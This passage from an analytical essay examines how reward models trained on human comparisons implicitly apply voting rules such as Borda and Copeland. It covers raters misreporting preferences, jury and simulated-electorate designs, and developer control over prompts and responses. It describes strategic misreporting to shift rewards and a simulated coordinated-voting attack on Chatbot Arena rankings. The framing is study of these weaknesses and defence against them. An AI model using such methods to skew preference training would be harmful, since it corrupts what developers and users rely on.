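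Take one prompt, with unlimited comparisons and a score that can vary freely for each response. The Borda score of y is then the share of raters who prefer y to another response, averaged over the responses in the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues restate a theorem that the reward model ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. The proof is short:

1. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in r(y) no longer improves the fit.
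2. This happens only if the average winning rate that the model predicts for y equals its actual average winning rate, which is its Borda score.
3. The predicted rate rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

The 23 raters can serve as an example, with A, B and C now standing for responses to a prompt. The best-fitting scores are about −0.17 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C, which put the responses in the Borda order C, B, A.

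| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 44% |
| B over C | 57% | 49% |
| C over A | 65% | 57% |

The raters' preferences form a cycle, which no model that gives each option a single score can reproduce. The fitted model lowers each majority's share by about eight percentage points, which reverses two of the three majorities and removes the cycle. It gives C the highest reward, although 13 of the 23 raters prefer B to C. Schulze and ranked pairs would choose B.

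Many developers simplify the comparisons before training by labelling each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. In the example each response wins one, so all three get the same reward. Three reasonable ways of handling the same 23 rankings therefore give a win for C, a win for B and a three-way tie.

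The two versions also give raters different opportunities to rate strategically. Under the Borda version, C wins, which is only the second choice of the nine raters who rank B, C, A. If two of them falsely report that they prefer A to C, the totals become 24 for B, 23 for C and 22 for A, and B gets the highest reward. Under the Copeland version, one of the raters who rank A, B, C can break the tie by claiming to prefer B to A. B then beats both A and C, and the rater gets their second choice instead of a tie.

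The theorems on Schulze and ranked pairs do not apply to either version, and the voting rule is not the only difference. A language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses, so there is no short list of options. Raters compare only a few responses, on prompts the developer chose. The reward model has to extend their judgments to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part. A dishonest comparison can therefore affect the language model's behaviour in conversations the rater never saw, but the rater can hardly predict how.

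Nor does this process end with a winner. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β·r(y)) and rescales the results to add up to one, where β controls how strongly the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. If the model originally gave A, B and C equally often, the outcome would be:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
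| After training with β = 1 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| After training with β = 20 | 0.2% | 24% | 76% |

C's small lead over B in the reward model becomes large when β is high. A coalition that shifts the rewards slightly could therefore achieve a lot or almost nothing, depending on β, which the developer controls and raters normally don't know.

Yet a developer who wanted to use Schulze or ranked pairs here would not need a new kind of data. Both rules, like the Borda count, can be calculated from head-to-head margins, and a complete set of comparisons among a fixed list of responses provides those margins.

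### Proposals to use an explicit voting rule

Conitzer and colleagues proposed making the hidden voting rule explicit and sketched several designs in their paper on social choice and AI alignment.

In the simplest arrangement, a jury of several raters ranks the same responses to each prompt. A voting rule merges their rankings into one, and the developer trains the reward model on the merged ranking. This would be close to the votes in the complexity theorems. With four responses per prompt and ranked pairs as the rule, a juror who wants a particular response to win has six ballots to test, one for each order of the other three responses.

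Small juries would make manipulation much easier in one respect, because a single vote would be decisive more often. If each juror is equally likely to prefer either of two responses, one juror in a jury of five decides the contest between them 37.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for one extra rater on a panel of 1,000. However, the developer can choose who sits on each jury, which can make it harder for colluders to vote together. Suppose ten people in a pool of 1,000 are colluding and the developer fills each five-person jury at random. About 5% of the juries will contain at least one of them, but only about one in 1,100 will contain two. The colluders could hardly ever combine their votes on the same prompt, though all ten could follow the same voting strategy whenever they were called.

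In another design, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then combines the predicted ratings of a simulated sample that represents the population. This could correct for an unrepresentative group of raters, but it also gives raters a new way to manipulate the result, because one rater's lie may alter the predicted ratings of everyone the model treats as similar to that rater.

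In the most radical design, the system simulates a vote each time somebody uses it. The model writes many responses, predicts how a large imaginary electorate would judge them and returns the winner. No person casts a ballot, so, as with the Habermas Machine, anybody who wanted to influence the result would have to change the data behind the predictions.

Conitzer and colleagues did not recommend Schulze or ranked pairs for any of these. Ranked pairs appears in their paper only in the 23-voter example. They argued for first deciding which properties matter in each setting, and singled out independence of clones, which means that adding near-copies of an option does not change which of the other options wins. Schulze and ranked pairs have this property, unlike the Borda count. That seems a better reason to prefer the two rules for AI training than the complexity of manipulating them.

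They also raised the possibility of building several AI systems for groups that disagree, instead of forcing one result on everybody. OpenAI's 2025 study similarly suggested several sets of default behaviour that reflect different values. People who can choose a set they like would have less reason to vote strategically over the others, unless they care how the model treats other people.

### Whether raters would coordinate

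A developer might reasonably doubt that anyone would manipulate a vote on AI policies. A paid annotator who spends a minute on each comparison has little to gain from joining a coalition, and the results of the exercises described above were not binding on anyone.

The best evidence that people could coordinate their ratings successfully comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a widely watched ranking of models, so a high position has commercial value. In 2025 researchers used records of past votes to simulate attacks on the ranking. They showed that a group could raise a chosen model's position by learning to recognise its answers and voting for it every time. They did not show that such coordination was common.

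In these attacks, the attackers all vote for the same model whatever they think of its answers, and they need enough votes to change the result. A voting rule that makes it hard to gain by misreporting a ranking offers no defence against this. The operator would have to look for accounts that behave alike, or limit how many votes one person can cast.

Conitzer and colleagues consider multiple accounts a serious concern for any vote held over the internet. A rule is "false-name-proof" if nobody can benefit from taking part more than once under different names. Schulze and ranked pairs are not false-name-proof, because someone with enough accounts can outvote everyone else. The number of accounts a person can open may therefore matter more than how much computing any voting strategy requires.

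A single rater can also distort a result without much thought. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it a 6. That person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by answering 0. Taking the median, as in the training method Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed, would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

How much voters have at stake depends on the kind of rule. Constantin reports that most rules in the October 2026 Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where OpenAI considers them necessary to protect people. Someone who dislikes a default can usually override it with an instruction. Organisations that want to change how the model treats everyone else have more at stake, as do people affected by a firm limit. But the firm limits are the rules OpenAI is least likely to change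 in response to public input.

### The developer chooses the slate, the raters and the outcome

In all the consultations on AI policy described here, the developer had more influence over the result than any coalition of raters could have had. OpenAI chose the prompts for its 2025 study and generated the responses. It acknowledged that the choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that the English requirement and others biased the selection of participants. Participants could rank the four responses they were given but could not propose their own.

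Computational complexity doesn't prevent this manipulation either, because an organiser with a short slate can check every way of removing options from it. In a real consultation the organiser may not need to calculate, since staff who know roughly what the public thinks can leave out an unwelcome option before anybody votes.

A developer can also influence the result by accident. Suppose that the model which writes the responses in the 23-rater example produces three versions of C in slightly different words, and that the raters split evenly between the versions. The Borda totals are then:

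| Response | One version of C | Three versions of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 36 |
| B | 24 | 50 |
| C | 25 | 48 for each version |

B now gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed. B beats C head to head, and that win now counts three times. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in such a sample often reflects how the developer generated and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer. Developers can easily remove exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

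Somebody has to interpret the raters' answers. OpenAI used a reasoning model to decide what the Spec implied for each response, and admitted that a different model might have ranked the responses differently. It did not ask the participants whether they supported the amendments it drew from their rankings. A person who ranks highest a frank answer to one political question may not want a general rule in favour of frank political answers.

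OpenAI gave a substantial reason for keeping the final decision. Participants judged single responses and did not have to consider what would happen if a model gave the same kind of answer to millions of people. A response that seems harmless in one conversation might help someone run a targeted political persuasion campaign. Participants also judged each issue separately, so someone could favour erotic content without weighing it against children's safety. A developer that automatically adopted the participants' favourite would ignore risks they had not been asked about.

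The same discretion allows a developer to set aside results that are merely inconvenient. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions of this importance without any political accountability. Publishing the evidence partly answers that objection. OpenAI released its study's data and described which proposals it had adopted and which it had not, so outsiders can count the rankings themselves and ask the company to explain any differences. But they cannot learn the opinions of people OpenAI did not recruit, or how participants would have ranked responses it did not show them.
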